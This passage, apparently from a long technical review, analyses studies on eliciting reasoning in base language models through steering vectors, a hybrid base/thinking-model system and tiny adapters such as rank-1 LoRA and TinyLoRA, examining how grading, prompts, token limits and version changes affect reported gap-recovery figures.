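The size trend is also hard to interpret because the kind of base model changes along with size. The two small distilled pairs use a mathematics-specialised Qwen model and a Llama model, while the two large ones use general Qwen2.5 models. Between the two general models, at 14B and 32B, average recovery hardly changes (18.6% to 19.7%). Llama-3.1-8B also starts from a much lower score than the others, 32.3% on MATH500, and distillation added over 60 points. At least some of that gain was probably new knowledge, so the researchers' explanation seems quite plausible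 here.

All four RL-trained models, however, come from one project that used the same training recipe and Qwen2.5 base models throughout. There is no RL-trained Llama pair. Qwen2.5 models appear to have memorised parts of MATH500, and steering could help a model recall solutions as well as work them out. The held-out MATH problems don't remove this worry, because they were held out only from the vectors' training. They come from the same public dataset as MATH500, and Hu and colleagues also drew on that dataset for their RL training.

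Distilling Qwen2.5-32B on solutions written by Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B would be a useful experiment. The new model would learn by imitation, but from text close to what its base model might write. If the hybrid then recovered most of the gap, the training text would be the important factor, and RL would matter mainly because it keeps that text close to the base model's own.

### The limit of 2,048 tokens

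The distilled pairs could also be at a disadvantage because every model in the tests had the same 2,048-token limit as the training solutions. A hybrid that reasons at length, as R1 does, may run out of tokens before it answers.

*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on a teacher's reasoning wrote longer answers to MATH500 problems than base or RL-trained models did. Their wrong answers were also more repetitive. In one, the model wrote "wait" 577 times and never gave a final answer.

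Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, measured the cost of such limits with Qwen3-8B, a dual-mode model, meaning one that can answer with or without a visible reasoning trace. With the trace, it scored 54.8% on MATH-500 at 2,048 tokens and 71.0% at 4,096. Without the trace, it scored 68.4% at the lower limit. They split the accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = F × (accuracy of finished answers) + (1 − F) × (accuracy of unfinished answers)

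Here F is the share of answers that finish within the limit. On GSM8K with a limit of 512 tokens, 37.4% of the answers finished, and 99.0% of those were right. Of the unfinished answers, 31.8% were right, because the marking program could sometimes extract a correct number from them. The formula gives an overall accuracy of 56.9%, which matches the observed value.

Suppose that 60% of a hybrid's answers finish within the length limit, that 90% of those are right, and that 30% of the unfinished ones are right. Its accuracy is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%, almost exactly what the hybrid with R1-Distill-32B scores on MATH500. Without a limit, it might score 90%. The 60% is invented, and Venhoff and colleagues don't report how many of the hybrids' answers finished, but the length limit could account for part of the low recovery.

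A problem with this explanation is that the limit should also lower the distilled models' scores, yet they score between 93.4% and 97.5% on MATH500, higher than their makers published. The makers' scores below for the distilled models come from *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which gives none for the Llama-based model. Those for the RL-trained models come from Hu and colleagues.

| Thinking model | MATH500 score in the hybrid study | Makers' score | Gap recovered | Gap recovered, using the makers' score |
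|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | 36.6% | 31.0% | 95% | 241% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | 58.6% | 58.0% | 83% | 85% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 87.6% | 81.4% | 50% | 67% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 95.8% | 92.2% | 60% | 67% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 93.4% | 83.9% | 6% | 9% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 97.0% | 93.9% | 18% | 20% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 97.5% | 94.3% | 15% | 16% |

The largest discrepancy is for R1-Distill-1.5B. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) measured about 77% for this model with a limit of 8,192 tokens. A score of 93.4% with a quarter of that limit is hard to believe if the marking was equally strict.

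The grader may be the reason. Thinking models often reach the right answer early and then spend a long time checking it. A language model grading such a solution might accept the answer even if the text breaks off during the checking, whereas an automatic grading program normally looks for a final answer in a set format. Claude's grades agreed well with a human's (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the human may have been equally lenient with unfinished solutions. Alternatively, the thinking models may have had a higher limit than the one stated.

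The last column of the table is only a rough check, because the base models and hybrids keep their scores from the more generous grader. The 241% again comes from dividing by a tiny gap. For the other models, using the makers' scores raises recovery somewhat, and the difference between RL-trained and distilled models remains. So the unusually high thinking scores don't cause that difference, but they leave it unclear how much the token limit affected the hybrids.

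### The base model that would not backtrack

The 76% seems at first to conflict with Ward and colleagues' finding that steering a base model didn't make it backtrack. If base models can already reason, they should be able to backtrack.

The two studies agree on the one pair of models they share, Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, where the hybrid recovered −2.6% of the gap on average. The high recovery comes from other models, which differ in both training and base family, and mainly from other behaviours. Using a vector to make Qwen2.5-7B set out a calculation doesn't show whether Llama-3.1-8B can question its own work.

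The methods also differ. Ward and colleagues made their vectors by averaging activations and counted words, while the hybrid study optimised its vectors and measured correct answers. The Llama hybrid could have succeeded where the earlier vectors failed, since one of its 15 categories, "Self-Checking", covers sentences that begin with "Wait" or "Hold on". But we can't tell from its accuracy whether that vector worked. The base model might have written "Wait" and then found nothing to correct, or it might never have written it.

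Backtracking alone also doesn't explain the Llama hybrid's failure. In their tests of the thinking model, Ward and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of its sentences were backtracking, or about one sentence in every two 30-sentence solutions. These rare steps may still matter a great deal on hard problems, because a single correction can fix a wrong answer. But the Llama hybrid gained nothing even on GSM8K, where the base model scores 45.6% and the thinking model 94.3%, and where clear working alone should have helped.

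## Why the recovered share changed between 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Venhoff and colleagues reported that their hybrid recovered up to 91% of the accuracy gap. That figure came from Qwen2.5-32B steered with QwQ-32B on MATH500. In the 2026 version of the study, the same pair recovers 14.3% on the same benchmark. The older results still circulate, for example in Oxford University's research archive, which lists the study with its October abstract.

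The recovered share fell mostly because the hybrid's score dropped from 84.4% in October 2025 to 66.3% in 2026. The researchers changed so much between the two versions that no experiment isolates the cause. But the October controls suggest that one likely cause is that the 2026 system lacks the general-purpose steering vector used in the earlier version.

### The October system

In both 2025 and 2026, the base model wrote the text, and the thinking model determined when to steer and which category vector to use. Each base model had about 15 category vectors. The October 2025 system also had a bias vector and a search over steering strengths.

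The bias vector was a steering vector trained on the thinking model's whole solutions, whereas each category vector was trained on one kind of step. Training on whole solutions favours whatever makes the base model's text more like the thinking model's in general, such as writing out the working or using certain stock phrases. The hybrid added both the bias vector and the chosen category vector. Because the bias vector is always the same, it contains no information about which step should come next.

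The search did the job that a trained network does in 2026. At each steered token, the hybrid tried several strengths and several windows (a window is the stretch of recent tokens whose activations receive the vector). Each combination gave a candidate for the next token, and the hybrid kept the one that the thinking model found most likely. Suppose it tries two strengths and two windows after "So x is 4.":

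| Strength | Window | Candidate | Probability according to the thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Last token | The | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | Last 10 tokens | We | 0.20 |
| 1 | Last token | Let's | 0.60 |
| 1 | Last 10 tokens | Wait | 0.10 |

The hybrid writes "Let's". *Reproducibility Report for 'Base Models Know How to Reason'* (Nasvytis, 2025) describes this step as a guardrail based on perplexity, which for a single token is 1 divided by its probability. The perplexity is about 1.7 for "Let's" and 20 for "The". The guardrail is useful because steering a model too strongly makes it write nonsense, which the thinking model will give a low probability.

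However, the search also gives the thinking model some influence over the wording. Choosing one of four candidates can convey up to 2 bits of information beyond the choice of category, and the October argument about how little information 15 vectors can hold omits these bits.

### How much of the 91% needed the right vector

The researchers ran three controls on the pair that produced the 91%. These are the results on MATH500:

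| System | Accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (Qwen2.5-32B) | 63.4% | 0% |
| Bias vector only | 76.8% | 58% |
| Random vectors in place of the category vectors | 77.2% | 60% |
| Category vectors at random times | 77.8% | 63% |
| Full system | 84.4% | 91% |
| Thinking model (QwQ-32B) | 86.4% | 100% |

The bias vector alone closes 13.4 points of the 23-point gap between the two models. This control and the other two score within five problems of each other out of 500, a difference that could easily be chance. So steering can close roughly 60% of the gap without applying the right category vector at the right time.

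The full system solves 33 more problems than the best control, which is probably too many to be chance. A reader who thinks the bias vector only fixes the style of the answers could take 76.8% as the true baseline. From there, the full system recovers 7.6 of the remaining 9.6 points, or 79%. On that view, the category vectors close most of the remaining gap, but that gap is much smaller than the headline one.

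But the bias vector may do more than fix style. If a constant push makes the base model reason better, the base model must be determining many of the steps, and their order, by itself. That would be good evidence that it could already carry out those steps, but also evidence against the idea that it mainly lacks timing. The accuracy figures don't distinguish better reasoning from a change in style, because accuracy would also improve if the vector only made the model write out its working instead of answering too early.

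In the 2026 controls, the two RL pairs tested with random vectors scored below their base models, whereas the October system with random vectors still recovered 60%. The bias vector probably kept the October scores up, though the two sets of tests also used different thinking models.

### A wider search

The October results also depended on how many candidates the hybrid tried. For Qwen2.5-14B on GSM8K, it recovered none of the gap at first, but 64.7% after the researchers widened the search.

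One explanation is that the first set of strengths and windows didn't suit this model. A vector can point in a useful direction and still fail if it is added too weakly to change the next token or so strongly that it spoils it. If this explanation is right, the wider search gives the better estimate of what the vectors can do.

The other explanation is that more candidates give the thinking model more control over the text. Suppose each candidate has a 20% chance of being the token the thinking model would have written. If the candidates were independent, at least one would match 59% of the time with four candidates (1 − 0.8⁴) and 97% of the time with 16. The benefit would be smaller in practice because real candidates come from the same vectors at different strengths, so they are far from independent. But in the extreme case where the candidates include every token in the vocabulary, the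 hybrid would copy the thinking model at every steered position, and its accuracy would be very weak evidence about the base model.

The random-vector control gives some evidence of how much the search contributes. If the control used the same search as the full system, letting the thinking model choose among candidates from random directions raised the bias vector's result by only two solved problems, so the search can't have been very powerful by itself. But the control used Qwen2.5-32B and the original search. Running it with the wider search on Qwen2.5-14B would be more informative.

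In 2026, without any search, Qwen2.5-14B recovers 22.2% of the gap on GSM8K with R1-Distill-14B as the thinking model.

### The same pair in 2026

All three MATH500 scores for Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B changed between the versions:

| | October 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.4% | 60.9% |
| Hybrid | 84.4% | 66.3% |
| Thinking model | 86.4% | 98.3% |
| Gap recovered | 91% | 14% |

To see how much the base and thinking scores contribute, we can put the old hybrid score into the 2026 results:

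(84.4 − 60.9) / (98.3 − 60.9) = 23.5 / 37.4 ≈ 63%

The wider gap alone would have lowered recovery from 91% to 63%, and the hybrid's lower score accounts for the further fall to 14%. Putting the new hybrid score into the October results instead lowers recovery to 13%. Either way, the hybrid's score accounts for most of the change.

The 2026 hybrid also scores 10.5 points below what the bias vector achieved alone in October, so the missing bias vector is an obvious possible cause of the change. The October hybrid gained 21.0 points over its base model. Subtracting the bias vector's 13.4 points leaves 7.6, compared with the 5.4 points the 2026 hybrid gained.

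The match is suggestive, but the effects needn't add up like this. In 2026, the researchers trained the category vectors without a bias vector beside them, so each could have learned some of its general effect. They also changed several other things:

| Part of the study | October 2025 | 2026 | Evidence about its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias vector | Yes | No | Added 13.4 points by itself in October |
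| Steering strength | Search, with the thinking model choosing the result | Set by a trained network | A wider search raised recovery for one pair from 0% to 64.7% |
| Training data | Passages sorted by category | Tokens where the two models disagree, from a new mix of questions | None |
| Prompt for the base model and hybrid | Asked for step-by-step reasoning | Question and answer only | Large for the base model on GSM8K, small on MATH500 |
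| Grading | Method not stated | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None for this pair |

The October experiments show what the bias vector and the search did within the October system, but not what either would add to the 2026 system. The researchers trained the category vectors and the strength network together, so the effect of the new training data can't be separated from the effect of the new way of setting the strength.

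Grading is easier to investigate. The thinking model, QwQ-32B, gained almost 12 points on MATH500 between the versions, even though steering has no effect on its score. The likely reasons are changes in the prompt, the sampling, the length limit and the grader. Running the 2026 grader on the October answers would show how much of the change comes from grading alone, without new training.

### The effect of the prompt

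Qwen2.5-32B scores 92.6% on GSM8K when the prompt asks it to reason step by step, but only about 69% with the bare prompt from 2026. On MATH500, the scores are 63.4% and about 61%. The gap is probably smaller there because competition problems lead the model to write out some working without being asked. The grading also changed between these measurements, but a different grader is unlikely to lower the score by 23 points on one benchmark and only two on the other.

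So a request for step-by-step reasoning would apparently have produced about 23 of the 26 points that the 2026 hybrid with Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B gained on GSM8K. Using the prompted base model as the starting point lowers that hybrid's recovery from 93.6% to

(95.5 − 92.6) / (97.2 − 92.6) = 2.9 / 4.6 ≈ 63%

The hybrids with R1-Distill-32B and QwQ-32B look even worse. They score about 78% on GSM8K, about 14 points lower than the base model with a better prompt and no steering.

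These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the hybrids, which would probably also benefit from the better prompt. Running the base model and the hybrid with each prompt would show how much steering adds when the model is already writing out its working.

The prompt can't explain the fall from 91% to 14% in the same way, because that fall occurred on MATH500, where the base score barely changed. The prompt may still have affected the hybrid, since an instruction to reason could make a base model easier to steer even on problems where it doesn't raise the unsteered score, but neither version of the study tested this.

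### A new label for QwQ-32B

Venhoff and colleagues also changed how they classified QwQ-32B. In an earlier abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, they counted five RL-trained models and four distilled ones. In the later abstract, they counted four RL-trained models, four distilled ones and one mixed model, QwQ-32B.

The new label fits QwQ-32B's training better and also sharpens the contrast between the groups. In the final 2026 results, counting QwQ-32B as RL-trained would lower that group's average recovery from 76% to 65%. According to the earlier abstract, recovery was much higher for the RL-trained models than for the distilled ones, but the abstract gives no figures, so we can't tell whether QwQ-32B was already an exception then.

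A more important consequence is that the main evidence for the "when" answer now comes from different models, although the study's title hasn't changed. The best October result came from a model that now falls on the low-recovery side, and the 76% comes entirely from the Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which the researchers added after October. Anyone who cites the 91% as support for the claim about RL is citing a result that the 2026 version no longer reproduces, for a model that it no longer counts as purely RL-trained.

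### A student's reproduction

In December 2025, Nasvytis, a PhD student at Stanford, tried to reproduce the October system as coursework. Nasvytis reused the sparse autoencoder's categories, retrained 15 category vectors and a bias vector, and built the hybrid from the published code. Nasvytis had only enough computing power for the smallest pair, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with R1-Distill-1.5B, and tested the hybrid on 500 GSM8K problems.

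The 91% figure couldn't be tested on this pair. In the October study, the base model scored 83.8% on these problems and the thinking model scored 80.8%, so there was no gain to recover. The only possible check was whether the three scores were about the same.

Nasvytis noticed that the October version doesn't state how the researchers graded the answers. The published code offers two methods: a language model as judge, by default GPT-4.1, or a parser that extracts the final number. Nasvytis chose the parser because it was cheaper. In a pilot with ten problems, it rejected several correct hybrid answers because of their format, such as a boxed 18 followed by a few more words. Nasvytis then wrote an extended parser that accepts more formats, and reported the results with both:

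| Model | October study | Original parser | Extended parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 83.8% | 66.4% | 78.4% |
| Hybrid | 80.8% | 51.8% | 59.4% |
| Thinking | 80.8% | 63.4% | 70.2% |

Nasvytis concluded that the reproduction had not matched the published numbers, and considered the grading the most likely reason. Grading may explain the generally lower scores, but it is a less convincing explanation for the hybrid's result. The extended parser raised the base model's score by 12.0 points and the hybrid's by only 7.6, so the hybrid's gap below the base model grew from 14.6 points to 19.0. If unusual formatting were the hybrid's main problem, a more flexible parser should have narrowed that gap.

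Other explanations are possible. The extended parser may still miss some formats, and Nasvytis may have searched fewer strengths and windows than the original study, which could matter a lot given the results for Qwen2.5-14B. Nasvytis also doesn't rule out a bug. The project is weak evidence against the October results because it is one student's attempt on a pair with nothing to recover, and it isn't direct evidence about the 2026 system.

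The recovery formula is unreliable when the thinking model scores no higher than its base model. With the extended parser, the formula gives (59.4 − 78.4) / (70.2 − 78.4) ≈ 232% for a hybrid that scored 19 points below the base model.

The two parsers read the same answers, so the differences of 7 to 12 points between them come from grading alone. Differences that large can change which model scores higher. R1-Distill-1.5B trailed its base model by 3 points on GSM8K in October, but in the 2026 version it leads by almost 17, with 90.8% against 74.0%.

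## Vectors and very small adapters that produce reasoning without a thinking model in the loop

In the hybrid system, a thinking model determines where to steer and which vector to use. If a base model improves without this help, more of the reasoning must be its own. Several groups have tried steering without a thinking model, some with vectors computed from examples and others with vectors or tiny weight changes trained by reward. Many used instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to chat and follow requests. Those results are weaker evidence about pretraining, because instruction tuning often includes worked solutions.

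### Steering without training

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models*, steered base models from the Qwen family. They ran two kinds of solutions through each model: long, correct ones with self-checks, and short, wrong ones without. They then picked the 150 neurons (single units inside a layer) whose activity differed most between the two. Most such neurons are in the last few layers. While the model wrote its own answers, they amplified these neurons according to a fixed schedule:

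A' = A · (1 + α f(t)), where f(t) = 0.17 − 0.033 log(t − 0.997)

Here A is the neuron's normal activity, t is the number of tokens since the last "wait", and α is 4. The numbers in f are for Qwen2.5-7B. With them, the formula multiplies the activity by about 2.4 one token after "wait", 1.4 after ten tokens and 1.07 after a hundred. Zhao and colleagues chose this shape because the neurons' activity naturally jumps after a "wait" and then fades.

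If a sentence contained at least five digits, the program started the next sentence with "wait", then left the following four sentences alone. This rule gives the method a timing signal, but a crude one, since it applies whether or not the calculation is correct.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500:

| Version | Accuracy | Answers with reflective phrases |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 69.2% | 10.2% |
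| Inserted "wait" only | 66.0% | 47.8% |
| Constant amplification only | 69.2% | 11.4% |
| "Wait" and constant amplification | 66.4% | 45.4% |
| "Wait" and fading amplification | 72.0% | 49.4% |

Inserting "wait" makes the model sound more reflective but lowers its score by about three points. With the fading amplification, it solves 14 more problems than the unsteered model, though some of that gain could be chance. The gain varies between models. The same method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 68.0% to 76.0%, but raised the older Qwen2-7B only from 30.8% to 31.2%.

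Zhao and colleagues also tracked the most relevant neuron in a base model and a distilled one. It was active at mostly the same positions in both, for example at "wait". This suggests that some of the internal response to "wait" exists before reasoning training. But responding to a "wait" already in the text is easier than writing one at a useful moment.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking General Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, used two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their method, GLoRE, adds two vectors at the middle layer:

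1. For a set of mathematics questions, they recorded the activation at the end of a long solution and at the end of an ordinary one. The average difference is the first vector, which they add only at the first token. Later tokens can still pick up its effect through attention.
2. For each new question, they look up the eight most similar questions in a stored collection and average the activations from ordinary solutions to them. They add this second vector at the final token.

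Together, the vectors raised the Qwen model from 72.8% to 76.2% on MATH problems and from 30.8% to 36.4% on GPQA's science questions. Used alone, the long-reasoning vector gave 74.2% on MATH and 32.3% on GPQA, and the vector from similar questions gave 73.4% and 33.8%. The vector from similar questions helped more on GPQA, so some of GLoRE's benefit may come from drawing out the model's knowledge of the subject.

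Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, provide even weaker evidence about base models. They tested base models (Pythia, 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters) only on completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave the groceries to", where the answer is Mary, and the gains were slight. For harder tasks they used the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct. They compared its activations on solved examples and on a contrast set (wrong answers or random strings of characters), found the main direction in which they differed, and added it at the middle layer.

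On GSM8K, accuracy improved when the steering strength was negative. This can happen because the method finds an axis without determining which end corresponds to good reasoning. A bigger concern is that accuracy rose and fell irregularly as the strength changed, so the best result probably overstates the benefit. A vector from a different task, deducing which animals are afraid of which, improved GSM8K accuracy almost as much.

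In one example, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. The unsteered model gives the total as 2.5 bolts. The steered model first writes that half of 2 is 1 bolt, then answers 3. The model could evidently do this arithmetic already, and the vector only led it to write the step down.

### Vectors trained by reward

Averaging activations produces a vector that correlates with good reasoning, but not necessarily the one that improves it most. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) searched for the most helpful vectors directly. They froze the model's weights, added a trainable vector at the end of every layer, and trained the vectors using RL with a reward for correct answers. Each layer has its own vector, which it adds at every token. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, this means training 28 × 1,536 = 43,008 numbers, compared with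 about 1.5 billion weights.

For comparison, they also trained all the weights of each model with the same reward. These are the GSM8K results after training on GSM8K:

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (base) | 0.63% | 73.84% | 78.91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 29.26% | 79.89% | 86.49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 1.08% | 70.36% | 76.49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.03% | 87.22% | 87.22% |

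For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors recover 94% of the gap. But the base score of 0.63% understates the model's ability to do primary-school arithmetic, because the scoring program accepted an answer only inside a particular LaTeX box, which a base model often doesn't write. On MATH500, the same model scores 1.5% here and 39.1% in the hybrid study, which used a different prompt and a less strict grader. A large part of the apparent gain therefore comes from the model learning to put its answer in the required format.

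The rest of the gain still seems substantial. Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.6% on GSM8K in the hybrid study. If that is its true starting point, the vectors recover about 80% of the gap instead of 92%. This estimate is rough because it combines scores from two graders.

The hybrid built from Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled thinking model gained nothing on GSM8K, but reward-trained vectors took the same base model about 25 points above its score in that study. The base model therefore probably had the skills, and the hybrid probably failed because its vectors weren't suited to bringing them out.

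Results are more mixed when the models are trained and tested on MATH. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 51.4% with steering and 44.5% with full training, but Llama-3.1-8B scored 22.1% with steering and 27.4% with full training. Sinii and colleagues suggest that training so few numbers guards against overfitting. They tried only a narrow range of training settings, so the full training may also have been poorly tuned for the small model.

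They conclude that RL mostly amplifies skills the base model already has. This conclusion relies on what they call a working assumption, that a vector can strengthen features in the network but can't create new ones. The assumption is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

### One vector at one layer

When every layer has a vector, it is hard to tell what each one does. In the follow-up study, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, the same group trained a vector at just one layer at a time. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra mathematical pretraining. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, most of them harder than GSM8K.

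| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model, sampling its tokens at random according to their probabilities | 14.3% |
| Base model, always choosing the most likely token | 24.8% |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4% |
| Vector at one of the two best layers, near the middle | about 40% |
| Vectors at all layers | 42.9% |
| Full training | 43.8% |

The steered and fully trained models also sampled their tokens. With the sampling base model as the baseline, a single middle-layer vector recovers about 87% of the gap, and the last-layer vector recovers 51%. However, the base model scores 10.5 points higher when it always chooses the most likely token. With that higher score as the baseline, which is a strict test for the vectors, they recover about 80% and 24%.

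No layer comes after the last-layer vector, so it just adds a fixed amount to each token's score. It mainly makes the answer more likely to start with "To", as in "To solve this problem". When the researchers removed the vector and instead put "To" at the end of the prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector.

The vector adds the same amount at every position, but its effect is concentrated on the first word because, when scores are turned into probabilities, the change in a word's probability depends on how probable the word already was under the base model. For example, if the vector adds 2 to the score for "To", it multiplies the odds of that word by about 7.4. This might raise its probability from 20% to 65% at the start of an answer, but only from 0.01% to about 0.07% in the middle of a calculation.

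The vector at the second-to-last layer acts differently, through the final layer's MLP, which processes each position separately. More than half of the gain remains if the vector skips that layer's attention. This vector promotes "To", words about the process (such as "calculations" in place of "solution"), line breaks, and the symbols that begin code comments. The researchers suggest that the process words may keep the model from ending its answer too early.

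In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector makes "Step" more likely as the first word, and its effect is smaller. When the model always chose the most likely token, writing "Step" in the prompt worked better than the vector, plausibly because the vector keeps affecting later parts of the answer, where it isn't useful.

The vectors trained at middle layers work best and are the least understood. When their effect reaches later layers, it is nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained there, so the middle-layer vectors aren't simply early versions of the later ones.

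The all-layer vectors also carry over between related models. Vectors trained on the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of the benefit it got from its own vectors. The same transfer gave 55% for Qwen2.5-7B and 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. Transfer from instruction-tuned to base models gave only 28% to 38%. One transfer, from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, lowered the receiving model's accuracy.

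### Rewards without correct answers

*Label-Free Steering* (Vakada, Li and Ji, 2026) trains steering vectors without even a 0-or-1 reward for matching the known correct answer. For each problem, the model makes 32 to 64 attempts, and the most common final answer is treated as correct. Attempts that agree with it earn +1 and all others −1. RL then adjusts one vector of 3,584 numbers at each of 28 layers, about 100,000 numbers in total, and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

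Trained vectors raised the base model Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 45.9% to 76.7%. The training used those same 500 problems, but the vectors also raised accuracy from 46.3% to 70.9% on 4,500 other MATH problems. Training with the true answers as the reward did no better, reaching 75.5% on MATH-500.

The untrained base model scores 73.4% when it answers each problem many times and its most common answer is counted. Voting alone therefore provides 27.5 of the 30.8 points gained with the vectors. The vectors mostly make the model give, in a single attempt, the answer it already gave most often.

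Format probably contributes too. An attempt with no readable answer can't agree with the majority, so training discourages it. When Vakada and colleagues applied the method to a vision-language model that answers questions about diagrams, part of the improvement came from fewer unreadable answers.

The starting score of 45.9% is itself low for this model. Four studies have steered Qwen2.5-7B on this benchmark, each with its own prompt and grading:

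| Study | Steering method | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Reflection vector from averaged activations | 44.8% | 56.8% |
| Vakada and colleagues | Vectors trained by majority vote | 45.9% | 76.7% |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Hybrid with Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 63.9% | about 75.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Inserted "wait" and fading amplification | 69.2% | 72.0% |

Unsteered scores for the same model and problems differ by up to 24 points, so comparing only the gains would be misleading. The majority-vote vectors appear to gain two and a half times as much as the hybrid, yet both end up at about 76%. The final scores aren't strictly comparable either.

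### Rank-1 adapters

An adapter is a small trainable addition to a model's weights. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). In its smallest form, rank 1, it changes what a weight matrix W does to its input x like this:

W'x = Wx + b(a · x)

The vector b works like a steering vector whose strength is a · x. The strength changes with x from token to token, so training can make the adapter respond to particular words or situations, which a constant vector can't do.

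Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, attached a rank-1 LoRA adapter to every attention and MLP matrix of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. They trained the adapters on 1,000 solutions written by R1, so this is a form of distillation. Together, the adapters have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

| Benchmark | Before training | Rank-1 adapter | Full fine-tuning | Gap recovered |
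|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

This looks very different from the hybrid's low recovery with distilled models, but the experiments differ in several ways. The adapter acts at every layer, its strength varies by token, and the model could already follow instructions. There may also have been less to recover, because the full fine-tuning used the same 1,000 solutions, whereas the R1-Distill models were trained on about 800,000 samples.

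Each pair of a and b gives one number per token, a · x, which the researchers could inspect. One of these numbers was consistently high at the word "Wait", and another at single-letter variables and exponents. Many others had no clear meaning. The parts attached to the MLP mattered most. Without them, the model did worse on one of the three benchmarks than it had before training.

Ward, Riechers and Shai also tried using the adapter's directions as ordinary steering vectors, but the results were inconclusive. They saw a noticeable effect only when they steered more than 50 times as strongly as the adapter normally does, and the model then tended to backtrack a lot. Perhaps the directions work only in combination, or only at the tokens where the adapter would apply them.

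### Thirteen parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made adapters much smaller than this. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes most of each weight change from the model's existing weights:

1. For each weight matrix, a standard calculation (singular value decomposition) finds the input directions the matrix amplifies most and the output directions they turn into. TinyLoRA keeps the top two.
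2. A few fixed random matrices P_i describe different ways of remixing these directions.
3. Training adjusts only the numbers v_i, which set how much of each remix to add. Many weight matrices share the same numbers.

In symbols:

W' = W + UΣ(v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + …)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V hold the directions and strengths from the first step. With 13 numbers of 16 bits each, the whole change fits into 26 bytes.

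Morris and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on GSM8K. The untrained model scored 76%.

| Trained numbers | RL | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised training worked best with at least a million parameters. The researchers attribute this to the model having to reproduce every token of a solution, including wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is correct. In RL, the only useful outside information is the reward, which is at most one bit per attempt, or at most four bits per problem with four attempts. A 26-byte change can't store the wording of thousands of solutions, but it can capture a general tendency that makes correct answers more frequent.

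This agrees with the hybrid's better results for RL-trained models than for distilled ones. The comparison isn't quite the same, because the supervised runs apparently used ready-made GSM8K answers rather than a thinking model's long reasoning.

Morris and colleagues suggest that 13 parameters are enough because the model already has the knowledge and only its style has to change, for example towards longer answers. The size of the gain depends on the baseline. Elsewhere in the same paper, the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K and the 13-parameter version scores 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15. On MATH500, training 13 parameters raised accuracy from 64.6% to 74.6%, compared with 78.2% for full training.

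They also found that larger models need fewer trained numbers, and that Llama models need about ten times as many as Qwen models. They say one possible reason is that Qwen saw similar problems in pretraining.

Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tried TinyLoRA on ten models, including ordinary base models. On MATH-500, RL with four trained parameters raised the score of the base model Qwen2.5-7B by 6.9 points, compared with 28.5 points for a conventional LoRA with 81 million parameters. The base models Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B improved by at most 1.9 points with up to four trained parameters.

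With so few numbers to set, RL isn't necessary. Kulkarni and colleagues replaced it with Bayesian optimisation, in which a program tries some values, measures how many problems the model solves, and uses all the results so far to choose the next values. Four numbers found this way raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 10.3 points, over a third of the large LoRA's gain. The other three base models' scores still hardly changed.

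The finding that a handful of numbers is enough applies mainly to Qwen. Llama-3.1-8B can also be steered, since the reward-trained vectors considerably improved its results on GSM8K. But those vectors contained about 131,000 numbers, and the random remixes in TinyLoRA may not include a direction that helps Llama.

### Timing without a timetable

A constant vector is the same throughout a solution, so it contains no information about when the model should plan, calculate or check the result. If the steered model still plans first and calculates later, the timing has to come from the base model's own processing of the text.

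The word "To" was an example at the last layer. In earlier layers, a constant vector can act like a lower threshold. Suppose a neuron makes the model write out an intermediate step, and its output is s − 3 when s is above 3 and zero otherwise. The signal s is larger when an intermediate step would help:

| Position | s | Output | s with the vector added | Output |
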